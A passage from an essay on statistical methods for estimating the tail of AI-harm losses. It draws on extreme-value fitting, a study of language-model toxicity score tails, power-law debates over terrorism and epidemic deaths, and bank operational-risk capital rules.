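After choosing u, the analyst usually estimates ξ and σ by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed excesses most probable. Hill's estimator, also popular, is more precise for heavy tails, but it assumes a power law, so it can only return a positive ξ and can't produce an estimate with an endpoint. Maximum likelihood allows all three cases, though Belzile and Davison warn that it can be badly biased in small samples, and that in their simulations it did worse once ξ reached 0.5. They add that such heavy tails are rare in applications. Such tails may not be rare for technological harm, since the α of 0.6 to 0.7 that Chen and Wang cite for cyber losses corresponds to a ξ of about 1.4 to 1.7.

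The usual margin of error goes back to Richard Smith's *Estimating Tails of Probability Distributions* (1987). With n excesses, and provided ξ is above −1/2, the standard error of ξ is approximately

(1 + ξ)/√n

To halve it, an analyst needs four times as many excesses.

### An example with 100 excesses

Suppose a record contains 1,000 AI incidents with known losses, of which 100 exceed $1 million. No public AI database clearly provides that many large losses with known sizes. The analyst sets u at $1 million and gets a best fit of ξ = 0.10 and σ = $1 million, which describes a slightly heavy tail.

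The standard error of ξ is 1.10/√100 = 0.11. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about −0.12 to 0.32. The next table shows what the two ends and the middle of this interval imply.

| | ξ = −0.12 | ξ = 0.10 | ξ = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss exceeded once in 1,000 incidents | $5.2 million | $6.8 million | $9.4 million |
| Loss exceeded once in 10,000 incidents | $6.6 million | $11.0 million | $21.3 million |
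| Loss exceeded once in 1 million incidents | $8.5 million | $22.6 million | $98.0 million |
| Largest possible loss | $11 million | No limit | No limit |

*The scale σ is $1.2 million, $1 million and $0.8 million respectively, because a fit with a lower ξ needs a larger σ to match the same losses.*

The same 100 losses are compatible with a hard limit of $11 million and with a power law that has no limit. If the right-hand column is correct, about one incident in 1,500 exceeds the maximum in the left-hand column. The three estimates of the loss exceeded once in 1,000 incidents, which is as far as the record extends, are within a factor of two of each other. But for the loss exceeded once in a million incidents, the highest estimate is more than eleven times the lowest.

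If the estimate stayed at 0.10, about 465 excesses would be needed to raise the lower end of the interval above zero. If one incident in ten exceeds the threshold, that requires about 4,650 incidents of known size. This is almost three times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database held in July 2026, and most of the incidents in the database had no usable dollar figure.

This interval treats the threshold as given, so the true uncertainty is wider. One of the methods that Belzile and Davison tried on the Padua rainfall selected 100 excesses and estimated ξ at 0.24. The formula then gives an interval from about zero to 0.48, but other methods applied to the same data gave estimates as low as 0.07. The formula also relies on an approximation that can be poor in small samples. For return levels, the uncertainty tends to extend much further above the estimate than below it, so a symmetrical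 margin can be misleading.

A fitted tail can lack an endpoint even when the true tail certainly has one. Junike and Oesting studied the errors of a neural network that prices financial options. These errors must have a maximum, because they vary continuously over a closed and bounded range of inputs, but they report that standard methods of estimating ξ often fail to give a negative value. They designed an estimator that always gives a negative value and tested it on 100 sets of 100,000 prices each. Its estimates were accurate for error sizes exceeded in 0.25% to 0.01% of prices, but unreliable for larger errors, because the location of the endpoint was too uncertain. Each set contained about ten of these larger errors, so the method became unreliable within the range of the data.

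### A false difference and a false endpoint

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how these problems arise in tests of language models. Developers usually report a model's average score for toxicity or accuracy. Zhou asked whether ξ could distinguish models that had the same average and the same mean score in their worst tenth of answers. The experiment measures severity as a toxicity score rather than in deaths or dollars, but it has an advantage over an incident record because Zhou could check a small sample by generating a larger one.

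Four models with downloadable weights each completed prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set for measuring toxic output. The classifier Detoxify scored every completion from 0 to 1. Before the main runs, Zhou fixed the rules for accepting a difference in ξ. Each model needed at least 500 excesses, the generalized Pareto distribution had to pass a goodness-of-fit test, and ξ had to be stable at neighbouring thresholds. The difference had to be larger than 0.10, with intervals that did not overlap.

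In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou compared the model Qwen2.5-3B with a copy whose inputs had random noise added. Setting the threshold at the top 5% of scores left 100 excesses for each version. The noise appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, a difference of 0.28. The goodness-of-fit test detected no problem, with p-values of at least 0.61 (anything above 0.05 is a pass). When Zhou repeated the comparison with 30,000 prompts, the two values were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of only 0.009.

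The standard error formula would have predicted that the two pilot estimates would be imprecise. It gives standard errors of about 0.17 and 0.20 for the estimates, and so about 0.26 for the difference between them. If the noise had no effect, chance would still produce a gap of 0.28 or more about one time in four. The goodness-of-fit test could not detect this imprecision, because it only checks whether the fitted curve is compatible with the data, and many different curves are compatible with 100 points.

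The full-sized runs produced a false endpoint. For the model Mistral Nemo, the top 5% of scores gave a ξ of 1.21, which implies an infinite average even though no score can exceed 1. The top 1% gave a ξ of −1.01, which implies a nearly flat distribution that stops at a maximum. The scores had piled up just below the cap, with 14% of that top 1% above 0.9. The classifier scored three completions within 0.003 of one another, although one was a fictional threat of violence, one a rant about a football club and one a quoted argument. The maximum came from the classifier's scale, so it does not measure how toxic the text could get.

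Here the goodness-of-fit test did help, rejecting the fit for three of the four models at the 5% threshold. Zhou then replaced each score s with ln(s/(1 − s)), which stretches the top of the scale so that a score of 1 moves to infinity. At the 1% threshold, all four models now passed the test, with ξ between −0.18 and 0.00, and Zhou concluded that the tails were light, with ξ near zero. Two of the four intervals were entirely below zero, but they do not establish that an endpoint remained, even though a negative ξ formally implies one. Normal distributions have no endpoint, yet they approach their limit of ξ = 0 so slowly that their best-matching ξ at the 1% level is about −0.13.

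The transformation also shows that ξ depends on how we measure severity. If losses in dollars follow a power law, their logarithms follow an exponential distribution, so ξ falls from 1/α to zero although the incidents are the same. A claim about the tail of AI harm has to be about a quantity people care about, such as deaths or money lost, rather than whatever score is easiest to compute.

On the new scale, Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds. At the top 3%, one pair, Qwen and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, passed every test except stability, with a difference in ξ of 0.139. No pair did so at the other four thresholds. Qwen's ξ varied so much between thresholds that the difference was well within the noise, so it failed the stability test. An analyst who had looked only at the top 3% would not have seen this variation and could have published the difference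 as a finding.

None of the six pairs met all the conditions. This is weak evidence that models never differ in tail shape, because at the 1% threshold only that same pair had average scores similar enough to compare. Its difference in tail shape was 0.095, just under the minimum of 0.10, and Zhou estimates that the procedure would detect a true difference of 0.10 less than half the time. Zhou also tried an uncapped severity score, based on how improbable each completion was according to Qwen2.5-3B, one of the four tested models. With this score, the generalized Pareto distribution failed the fit test for every model, apparently because the highest scores went to oddities such as computer code and boilerplate. Removing a cap is therefore not always enough to make the distribution fit, and a set of AI incidents that mixes different kinds of failure could have the same problem.

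Zhou's sample sizes follow from the standard error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ between two values of ξ, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs at least

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

excesses. Zhou calculates the following minimums for tails with ξ near zero.

| Difference in ξ to detect | Excesses needed per group | Prompts needed per group, with the threshold at the top 5% |
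|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |

These numbers are for a simple statistical test. In simulations, Zhou's stricter rules needed a true difference about one and a half times as large to reach the same 80%. Heavier tails also need more data, since the amount needed grows with (1 + ξ)². At ξ = 1, where the mean becomes infinite, that amount is four times the figure in the table.

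Suppose we want to know whether financial losses from AI have a heavier tail than those from ordinary software failures, and that ξ is 1.1 for AI and 0.9 for ordinary software. The mean loss would then be infinite for AI and finite for ordinary software, which would matter a great deal to an insurer. Detecting this difference would take about 1,570 losses above the threshold in each group. Zhou could get more excesses by running more prompts, but we would have to wait for more AI losses of that size to happen.

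## Fitting a power law and extrapolating from it

Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution means estimating from the data whether a tail is heavy. Many researchers instead assume a power law and estimate only its exponent. If α is 1.4, this assumption cuts the standard error of ξ by more than half for the same number of events, but the smaller error is misleading if the tail is not a power law.

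### Why a straight line is weak evidence

On a graph with two logarithmic axes, a power law becomes a straight line with slope −α:

log P(X > x) = −α log x + constant

Since Vilfredo Pareto's work on wealth at the end of the nineteenth century, researchers have plotted their data this way, drawn the best-fitting line through the points, and read the exponent off its slope.

The fitted slope is often badly wrong. In *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, Goldstein, Morris and Yen drew 10,000 numbers from a power law with an α of 1.5, and did this 50 times. The average estimate of α was 0.59 from a line through the full histogram, 0.78 from a line through a histogram with wider bins for larger sizes, and 1.50 from maximum likelihood. An analyst using either line would have concluded that the mean was infinite, when it was finite.

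The published exponents for these results are 2.5, 1.59 and 1.78, because papers on power laws usually report the density exponent, α + 1, and many of them call it α.

A plot can also look straight when there is no power law. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) plots three samples of 100 numbers, drawn from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution. All three look roughly straight. The usual measure of how well a line fits, r², doesn't help tell them apart, because a log-normal can stay close to a straight line over many factors of ten and so have a high r².

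### The procedure of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman

Their alternative begins with the exponent. For n events of sizes x₁ to x_n above a threshold u, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

α̂ = n / [ln(x₁/u) + … + ln(x_n/u)]

and its standard error is approximately α̂/√n. This α̂ is 1 divided by Hill's estimate of ξ. Suppose that four losses exceed a threshold of $1 million: $2 million, $3 million, $5 million and $20 million. The four logarithms add up to 6.4, so α̂ is 4/6.4, or about 0.63, with a standard error of 0.31. Four losses are far too few, and Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50. For whole numbers such as deaths, they subtract one half from u, an approximation that works well once u is about 6 or more.

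The formula returns an exponent for any data and any threshold, so the analyst also needs a way to choose u. Clauset and colleagues fit a power law above each possible threshold and find the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

D = max |S(x) − P(x)|

Here S(x) is the share of events above u that are no larger than x, and P(x) is the share that the fitted power law predicts. They keep the threshold with the smallest D, since D tends to be larger when u is too low or too high. In simulations they designed to be difficult, the method needed about 1,000 events above the true threshold to work well.

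A goodness-of-fit test then checks whether a power law is plausible. A computer generates perhaps 2,500 artificial records that follow the fitted power law above u and resemble the real data below it. It fits each record in the same way and counts how many have a larger D than the real one. If 10% or fewer do, Clauset and colleagues reject the power law. Passing the test means little when the record is short, because log-normal and exponential data with 100 events or fewer typically passed as well.

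The last step compares the power law with rivals such as the log-normal. For each event above u, the analyst takes the logarithm of its probability density under each fitted model and adds up the differences:

R = Σ [ln p₁(xᵢ) − ln p₂(xᵢ)]

A positive R favours the first model and a negative R favours the second. But R also varies by chance, so a test gives the probability of getting an R at least as far from zero as the observed one if neither model were better. When that probability is above 0.1, the data are not enough to choose between the two.

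Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 records that other researchers had thought might follow power laws. Seven failed the goodness-of-fit test, including forest fires, the fortunes of the richest Americans, and earthquakes. For earthquakes, a power law was plausible only with a cutoff that bends the far tail downwards. Of the 17 that passed, only the word frequencies in *Moby-Dick* gave convincing evidence for a power law over all the alternatives. The tests ruled out the log-normal for just one of the 24 records. The list of American power cuts from 1984 to 2002 was probably the most similar to a record of AI incidents. It had about 59 events above the threshold, and the tests could not rule out even an exponential tail.

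Two careful studies can estimate different power-law exponents for the same phenomenon. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) compares the exponents that Mark Newman published in 2005 with those of Clauset and colleagues. Eleven phenomena appear in both sets. Each should have had the same exponent in the two studies, but the estimates differed because the studies chose different fitting ranges and applied maximum likelihood differently. The published standard errors do not include the uncertainty from these choices, so they are only a lower limit on the total uncertainty.

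Raising the threshold may just make it harder to tell a power law from a log-normal. *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact* (2026) examines how far individual people travel. With a threshold of 0.25 km, the log-normal fit better than the power law for 72% of 200 people. At 1 km it fit better for only 31%, mainly because the share of undecided cases rose from 18% to 49%.

### How likely was an attack the size of 9/11?

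Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used these methods to extrapolate beyond a record. They estimated the probability that at least one terrorist attack from 1968 to 2007 would kill as many people as the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, in which they counted 2,749 deaths. Their database contained 13,274 deadly attacks. They removed the New York attack before fitting, so the largest remaining attack was a truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, that killed about 500 people.

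The Kolmogorov–Smirnov method gave a threshold of 10 deaths, and 994 attacks killed at least that many. The density exponent was 2.4, so α was 1.4. A rough version of the estimate needs only a few lines of arithmetic. The probability that an attack above the threshold kills at least 2,749 people is

(2,749/10)^(−1.4) ≈ 0.000385

or about 1 in 2,600. Among 994 attacks we should expect 0.38 of this size, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or about 32%.

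For their main estimates, Clauset and Woodard also allowed for the uncertainty in the exponent. They made 10,000 new records by drawing events at random from the real one, with repeats allowed, and refitted the power law to each. They did the same with a log-normal and with a stretched exponential, whose tail falls faster than a power law but more slowly than an exponential.

| Model | Probability of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval | One such attack in every |
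|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold chosen afresh for each record | 35% | 18–67% | 29,000 deadly attacks |
| Power law, threshold fixed at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% | 37,000 deadly attacks |
| Stretched exponential, threshold of 10 | 19% | 12–27% | 64,000 deadly attacks |
| Log-normal, threshold of 10 | 11% | 6–17% | 111,000 deadly attacks |

We cannot determine from the data which row is right. Clauset and colleagues had already run likelihood-ratio tests on an earlier version of the database, with 9,101 attacks. The p-value was 0.78 for the power law against the log-normal and 0.44 against the stretched exponential, so neither test came close to distinguishing the power law from the alternative. The log-normal fitted very slightly better than the power law. If that difference is real, confirming it with the same test would take about 35 times as many attacks.

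Yet with the same threshold, the power law predicts three times as many attacks the size of 9/11 as the log-normal does, even though 9/11 was only five and a half times the size of the largest attack in the fitted data. The disagreement grows with size, because a log-normal eventually falls faster than any power law. An extrapolation from small AI disasters to human extinction would span many more factors of ten.

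Clauset and Woodard's main conclusion was that 9/11 was not a statistical outlier, since every model gave it a probability well above 1%. That conclusion held when they varied the data, although the estimates changed a great deal. A second database, with a broader definition of terrorism, gave 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%. Fitting each type of weapon separately gave 56%. For attacks in economically developed countries, the estimate rose from 3% to 23% solely because they fixed the threshold at 10 deaths instead of letting the procedure choose it.

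### Objections and the reply

The *Annals of Applied Statistics* published six comments on the paper, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. In one of them, Reich and Porter (2013) fitted the more flexible generalized Pareto distribution to the same attacks. With a threshold of 10 deaths, the shape parameter ξ was 0.56 and the probability of an attack the size of 9/11 was 8.9%. With a threshold of 50, ξ fell to 0.34 and the probability to 1%. With a threshold of 100, ξ was −0.03 and the probability was practically zero, which would make 9/11 an outlier after all.

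Reich and Porter acknowledge that the power law gives much steadier results as the threshold changes. But this is partly because it has only one parameter and cannot fit a bend in the data. Of the 853 attacks that killed more than 10 people, 751 killed 50 or fewer, and these largely determine the exponent. Reich and Porter doubt that all 853 are comparable to 9/11. In the southern United States, they note, ordinary thunderstorms produce most of the rainfall but tropical storms produce most of the extremes, so records of thunderstorms are a poor guide to the worst floods.

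The power law can also be less stable than the generalized Pareto model. When Belzile and Davison used Hill's method to estimate the 100-year rainfall in Padua, the estimate kept rising as they included more of the smaller totals, unlike the generalized Pareto estimates.

Only 33 attacks exceeded Reich and Porter's highest threshold, 100 deaths, and the 90% interval for ξ ran from −0.45 to 0.25, so the data don't establish a thin tail. 9/11 also counts against a model that gives it a probability of at most 0.2%, unless it came from a different process from the other attacks, just as tropical storms form by a different process from other storms.

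Mohler (2013) found a flaw in how the procedure chooses its threshold. Far out in the tail, S(x) and P(x) are both close to 1, so the gap between them is tiny even if the model is badly wrong about the largest events. The procedure may therefore choose a threshold that suits medium-sized attacks. For bombings, the fitted power law visibly failed to fit the 40 to 50 deadliest attacks. When Mohler let the exponent change at 80 deaths, the probability of a bombing the size of 9/11 fell from 37% to about 4%. The 4% is no more trustworthy than the 37%, because Mohler picked the 80 by eye and had only 43 attacks beyond it. Still, a model that fitted slightly better reduced the estimate by a factor of nine.

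The intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) ran Clauset and Woodard's code on simulated data for which they knew the true probability. In four of six set-ups, the 90% intervals contained that probability about 90% of the time. In the other two, they contained it only 64% and 71% of the time.

Several critics rejected the assumption that attacks are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Clauset and Woodard had argued that the power law's good fit justified this assumption. Schoenberg (2013) pointed out that the sizes could follow a power law even if the attacks were not independent, and expected attacks to cluster in time as earthquakes do. Gill (2013) thought that the forty years probably covered more than one era of terrorism, since home-grown terrorism had declined sharply in Western Europe and emerged elsewhere. Gill also questioned measuring an attack's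 size by the number of deaths. The murder of one soldier in London in May 2013 frightened far more people in Western countries than attacks in Iraq that killed 449 people a week earlier.

White (2013) used assassinations of American presidents to show how a record of rare events can mislead. Nobody had assassinated a president by 1864, so a forecaster relying on the record alone would have expected none in the next forty years, but there were three. A forecaster in 1902 who extrapolated from those forty years would have expected five in the twentieth century, but there was only one more.

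Changes over time matter most for forecasts. The number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Clauset and Woodard therefore estimated the probability of another attack the size of 9/11 in 2012–2021 under three attack rates.

| Deadly attacks per year | Log-normal | Stretched exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4% | 7% | 12% |
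| 2,000 | 19% | 31% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 64% | 82% | 94% |

Mohler observed that this uncertainty came more from not knowing how many attacks there would be than from the choice of model. Even the power law gives a lower probability at 400 attacks a year than the log-normal does at 2,000.

Clauset and Woodard answered their critics in a *Rejoinder* (2013). They gave the power law some priority because it was the only tail model with published mechanisms for the frequency of large terrorist attacks. They also argued that a flexible model is more likely to overfit as the threshold rises and fewer events remain, and that there is no clear statistical rule for comparing models fitted to samples of different sizes. Their framework does not require attacks to be independent, and a better model of how attacks depend on one another could replace that assumption.

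The risk of overfitting is a good reason to distrust a fit to 33 attacks, but we would need to know that small and large attacks have the same causes before trusting an exponent that mostly reflects attacks with a few dozen deaths. Clauset and Woodard concede that researchers still dispute which of the proposed mechanisms, if any, is correct.

### What AI records lack

Clauset and Woodard had data on thousands of attacks, nearly a thousand of them above the threshold, and could measure the severity of each in deaths. Even so, their estimate depended heavily on the statistical model. Records of AI harm contain far fewer events and have no common unit of severity.

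*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) brings together 1,901 incidents from the public databases. Its codebook labels each one by kind of harm, AI subject, layer of impact and organisations responsible, but not by size. If every incident had a size and 7.5% were above the threshold, the same share as for terrorism, there would be about 140 events to fit. An α̂ of 1.4 would then have a standard error of about 0.12, which is quite precise. But the 140 events would be a mix of discrimination, security failures, misinformation and other harms, which an analyst should fit separately.

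*Whose Risks Count?* uses 24 categories of harm. If the incidents were spread evenly, each category would have about six events above the threshold, and the standard error of α would be 0.57. The 95% interval would run from about 0.3 to 2.5, which includes values that imply an infinite mean and values that imply a finite variance. To reach 994 events above the threshold in a single category, as Clauset and Woodard had for terrorism, we would need about 13,000 incidents of that kind, all measured in the same unit.

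Clustering would also be hard to check. If a database doesn't report when a harm began, *Whose Risks Count?* uses the incident's date in the database, so incidents may appear close together or far apart merely because of how someone filed them.

Counting the people affected might provide a common unit. The copy of the MIT ratings that Giudici and colleagues analysed has fields for numbers of people, although their severity scores did not use those fields. Such a count could put a chatbot error and a data leak on the same scale, but a leak of a thousand people's email addresses would then score the same as an accident that killed a thousand people.

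## Why short records usually understate the worst case

When the tail is heavy, an analyst who distrusts fitted curves and relies on the record alone will usually underestimate future losses. Even if the record is accurate and complete, the average past loss is usually too low as a forecast, and the largest past loss is usually too low as a guide to the worst case.

### The largest event and the average

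Suppose that losses above u follow a power law. Each has a probability of (u/x)^α of exceeding x, so among n losses we expect n(u/x)^α to do so. The typical largest loss is roughly the size that we expect one of the n to exceed. Setting n(u/x)^α = 1 gives

x = u × n^(1/α)

For 100 losses above $10,000 with α = 1.2, this is $464,000. The largest of 1,000 such losses would typically be 6.8 times as large. Someone who used the worst of the last 100 incidents to plan for the next 1,000 would probably prepare for far too small a loss.

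The average is too low because the record contains no losses from the far tail. If α is above 1, the mean of all losses is αu/(α − 1), and the mean of those above x is αx/(α − 1). Multiplying the second by the probability of exceeding x, and dividing by the first, gives the share of the true mean that comes from losses above x:

(u/x)^α × (x/u) = (x/u)^(1−α)

With x at the typical maximum, u × n^(1/α), the share is n^((1−α)/α).

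| α | True mean | Typical largest of 100 losses | Share of the mean from larger losses | The same share for a record of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20,000 | $100,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 1.5 | $30,000 | $215,000 | 22% | 5% |
| 1.2 | $60,000 | $464,000 | 46% | 22% |
| 1.1 | $110,000 | $658,000 | 66% | 43% |

*All losses exceed u = $10,000.*

If losses follow an exponential distribution starting at zero, increasing their number from 100 to 1,000 raises the typical maximum only from 4.6 to 6.9 times the mean.

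The sample average is still unbiased. If we collected many records of 100 losses, their averages would average out to the true mean. But a few records would contain a gigantic loss and have averages far above the true mean, while most of the others would have averages below it. When α is between 1 and 2, the probability that a record's average is below the true mean approaches 1/α as the record grows, which is 83% at α = 1.2 and 91% at α = 1.1. A longer record tends to have a smaller shortfall, but a shortfall is still likely.

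At α = 1.2, the average of 100 losses is typically about $40,000, while the true mean is $60,000. If the next loss is $3.2 million, a size reached about once in a thousand losses, the average jumps to about $71,000. Someone watching the average might think the danger had suddenly grown, although the process producing the losses had not changed.

When α is below 1, the mean is infinite, so the average of any record is too low. Corral (2020, *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*) notes that the largest event and the total both grow as n^(1/α) in this case, faster than the number of events, n. With α = 0.7, a record ten times as long typically has an average 2.7 times as high. If event size has a cap, the average stops growing only once the record is long enough to include events near the cap.

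### Records with no catastrophe

Often the record contains no catastrophe at all. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so by late 2026 people had used large language models widely for about four years. Suppose that no catastrophe of some specified kind happened in that time. If such events strike independently at a constant rate of λ a year, the probability of none in n years is e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

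e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. If none of 300 patients had a stroke, the risk of stroke could still be as high as 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask first how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, because a poor search can also find none.

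Four years without a catastrophe give an upper limit of 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months. To bring the limit down to one a century, we would need 300 such years, and the rate would have to stay constant throughout.

The rule gives an upper limit rather than an estimate, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cautions that it can suggest higher rates than the true ones for side effects nobody has seen. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 5% if catastrophes happen at an average rate of 0.75 a year, 67% at one a decade, and 96% at one a century. Four clean years are therefore good evidence against a rate of 0.75 a year, but they do little to distinguish one a decade from one a century.

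People have inferred too much from quiet periods before. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 armed conflicts from the past 2,000 years to test whether war has declined. Conflicts that killed more than 5 million people came 93 years apart on average. If they arrive at random at that rate, there is about a 52% chance of going sixty years without one. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the absence of such a war since the mid-twentieth century is far too little evidence to establish a decline, though they add that the data don't rule one out either.

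Some catastrophes can never appear in a record because they would have ended it. Shevchenko and Peters (2013), in *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II*, point out that databases of bank losses usually lack data from banks that collapsed. Suppose that each of 1,000 banks has a 2% chance a year of a loss that closes it. After ten years, about 817 remain, and their combined records cover 8,170 years without a ruinous loss. The rule of three would put the risk below 0.04% a year, but the true risk is more than fifty times as high.

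An investigator can correct this by finding the records of the failed banks. Human extinction allows no such correction, because anyone who looks at the historical record will find that it hasn't happened, whatever the risk was. Philosophers disagree about whether our survival is some evidence that the risk has been low. Either way, the rule of three does not apply, because it assumes that a catastrophe would have shown up in the data.

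### The shadow mean

If the average of the record is probably too low, we can use the shadow mean, calculated from a fitted tail, instead. With H as the largest possible harm (for deaths, the world's population), the method of Taleb and Cirillo first stretches the scale so that H moves to infinity:

z = L − H × ln[(H − y)/(H − L)]

Here y is the number of deaths and L is the smallest number under study. The formula hardly changes values far below H but makes values close to H enormous. The analyst fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the stretched values, converts the fitted curve back into deaths, and calculates its mean, which is now finite.

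Cirillo and Taleb rescaled each war's death toll to today's population, then estimated ξ at 1.59 (α = 0.63) for conflicts above a threshold of 145,000 deaths. The average conflict above the threshold killed 17.7 million people on this scale, but the shadow mean was 36.9 million, about twice as high. Thresholds from 50,000 to 1 million deaths gave ratios of shadow mean to observed mean between 1.85 and 2.88. The cap, H, mattered less, since raising it from 7.2 to 9 billion only increased the shadow mean to 40.4 million.

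Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, did the same for 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, the sample mean was 13.9 million deaths and the shadow mean 20.1 million. When the smaller epidemics were included, using the shadow mean raised the overall mean from 4.9 to 7 million. But only about 25 epidemics were above the threshold, so the estimate of ξ, 1.62, had a standard error of 0.52. The usual 95% interval would run from about 0.6 to 2.6, and at the lower end the mean would be finite even without a cap.

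Corral reanalysed the epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution fitted them as well as a power law. The estimated α also rose with the threshold, from 0.34 above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above 360,000 and more than 1 at the highest thresholds, as we would expect if the data were log-normal.

Corral also objects to how the method handles the cap. Stretching the scale changes even the largest death toll on the list, the Black Death's, by less than 1%, so the fit is practically the same as for a power law with no cap. The formula alone therefore determines how the probabilities fall as deaths approach the world's population. A different formula would give a different mean, and no epidemic has come close enough to that limit to show which formula is right.

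A third problem is missing data. The list contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, and Corral found ten Spanish epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths that it leaves out. Cirillo and Taleb had checked their results by altering and omitting observations, but that check can't account for epidemics that were never on the list. Smaller epidemics are the most likely to be missing, so the gap probably makes the average epidemic look deadlier than it was, which is the opposite of the error caused by a short record.

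Yet Corral's own calculation supports the point that sample averages usually fall below the true mean when the distribution has a heavy tail. As an exercise, Corral estimated the expected final death toll of an epidemic that has already killed a million people. The 18 past epidemics of that size killed 21 million people on average, but the fitted log-normal distribution gave an expected toll of 109 million, which Corral thought exaggerated. In simulations from the same log-normal, though, most sample averages were near 21 million, about a fifth of the true mean. Corral's criticism is therefore a good reason to doubt any particular shadow mean, but a much weaker reason to trust the sample average.

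### What happened when banks had to extrapolate

Bank regulators relied on this kind of extrapolation for years. In 2004 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, published the Basel II rules. These let banks use their own models to decide how much capital to hold against operational losses, which include the cost of lawsuits. American regulators made such models compulsory for the largest banks. The capital had to cover a year's total losses with 99.9% probability, so banks had to estimate the annual loss they would exceed once in 1,000 years.

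According to Shevchenko and Peters, a bank needed five years of its own loss data, or three when it started. It also had to consider other banks' losses, expert scenarios and the quality of its own controls. Even in 2014, many banks had no more than 10 or 15 years of data (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, 2014, *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*).

A single huge loss usually accounts for most of a very bad year. If a bank has ten losses a year, the annual total it exceeds once in 1,000 years is therefore roughly the size that one loss in 10,000 exceeds. In five years, the bank records only about 50 losses. Shevchenko and Peters calculated how many are needed to estimate the one-in-10,000 loss size to within 10% directly from the data, without fitting a curve. For one log-normal distribution, it took about a million losses, or 100,000 years of records at ten a year.

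The banks therefore had to fit curves and extrapolate. *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data* (Cope, Mignola and colleagues, 2009) examined whether the available data could meet the 99.9% standard. It found many of the problems "insurmountable" and proposed changing the rules. It also measured the estimation error for one log-normal distribution, and *Operational Risk Models and Maximum Likelihood Estimation Error for Small Sample-Sizes* (Larsen, 2015) extended that analysis to other distributions. The number of losses needed for a stable result varied greatly between distributions, and the most flexible distribution gave much less stable estimates.

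Opdyke (2014), in *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness*, gives a simulated example of the instability. The correct capital was $391 million. Estimates from 1,000 simulated records averaged $640 million, with a standard deviation of $834 million. Estimates from real data would probably be worse, because the simulated losses were independent and all came from one unchanging distribution.

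These estimates were too high on average, whereas the average of a short record is usually too low. They were too high because an error that makes the fitted tail too heavy raises the estimate by more than an equal error in the other direction lowers it. Suppose that losses are log-normal and that the standard deviation of their logarithms is 2. If an analyst estimates it at 2.2, the loss that only one in 30,000 exceeds will seem more than twice as large as it is. At 1.8, it will seem about 55% smaller than it is. The median estimate is still about right, according to Opdyke, so about half of all banks would hold too little capital even though banks would hold too much on average.

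Ames and colleagues describe a real, unnamed American bank that fitted a log-normal distribution to one category of its losses. Many combinations of the distribution's two parameters matched the data almost equally well. Depending on the combination, the bank needed $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion in capital.

A new record loss could sharply raise a bank's capital requirement, even after the bank had fixed whatever caused the loss. Because banks pooled their data, it could also raise other banks' requirements. Ames and colleagues give the example of fines for rigging LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. These fines could increase the capital required of banks that had no part in setting the rate. The largest shared database left out almost all details of each loss to protect the bank that had suffered it, so other banks could hardly argue that a loss was irrelevant to them. Statistical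 methods that give less weight to extreme losses would have made the models more stable, but those losses provided most of the information about the tail.

Most of these critics worked for banks or advised them, and banks benefit from lower capital requirements. But the regulators also lost confidence in the models. The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed to abolish them because they were complex and differed so much between banks that nobody could compare the results. The Committee added that the models had left some banks with too little capital. The final Basel III rules, agreed in 2017, replaced the models with a standard formula based on a bank's financial statements and its past losses.

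Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope, three members of the 2009 team who by then worked at two large European banks, thought the formula was no improvement. In *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (2016), they tested the proposed version on hypothetical and realistic cases. They found that it responded poorly to changes in a bank's risk, and that its results generally varied more between banks than those of models fitted to loss data.

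Ames and colleagues suggested a compromise in which banks would estimate a less extreme loss, such as the one exceeded once in 20 years, and regulators would set a multiplier to reach the 1,000-year level. Banks have enough data to estimate the 20-year loss much more reliably than the 1,000-year loss. But to choose the right multiplier, regulators would still have to decide how heavy the tail is. For a power law with tail exponent α, the multiplier is roughly 50^(1/α), which is 7 if α is 2 and 26 if α is 1.2.

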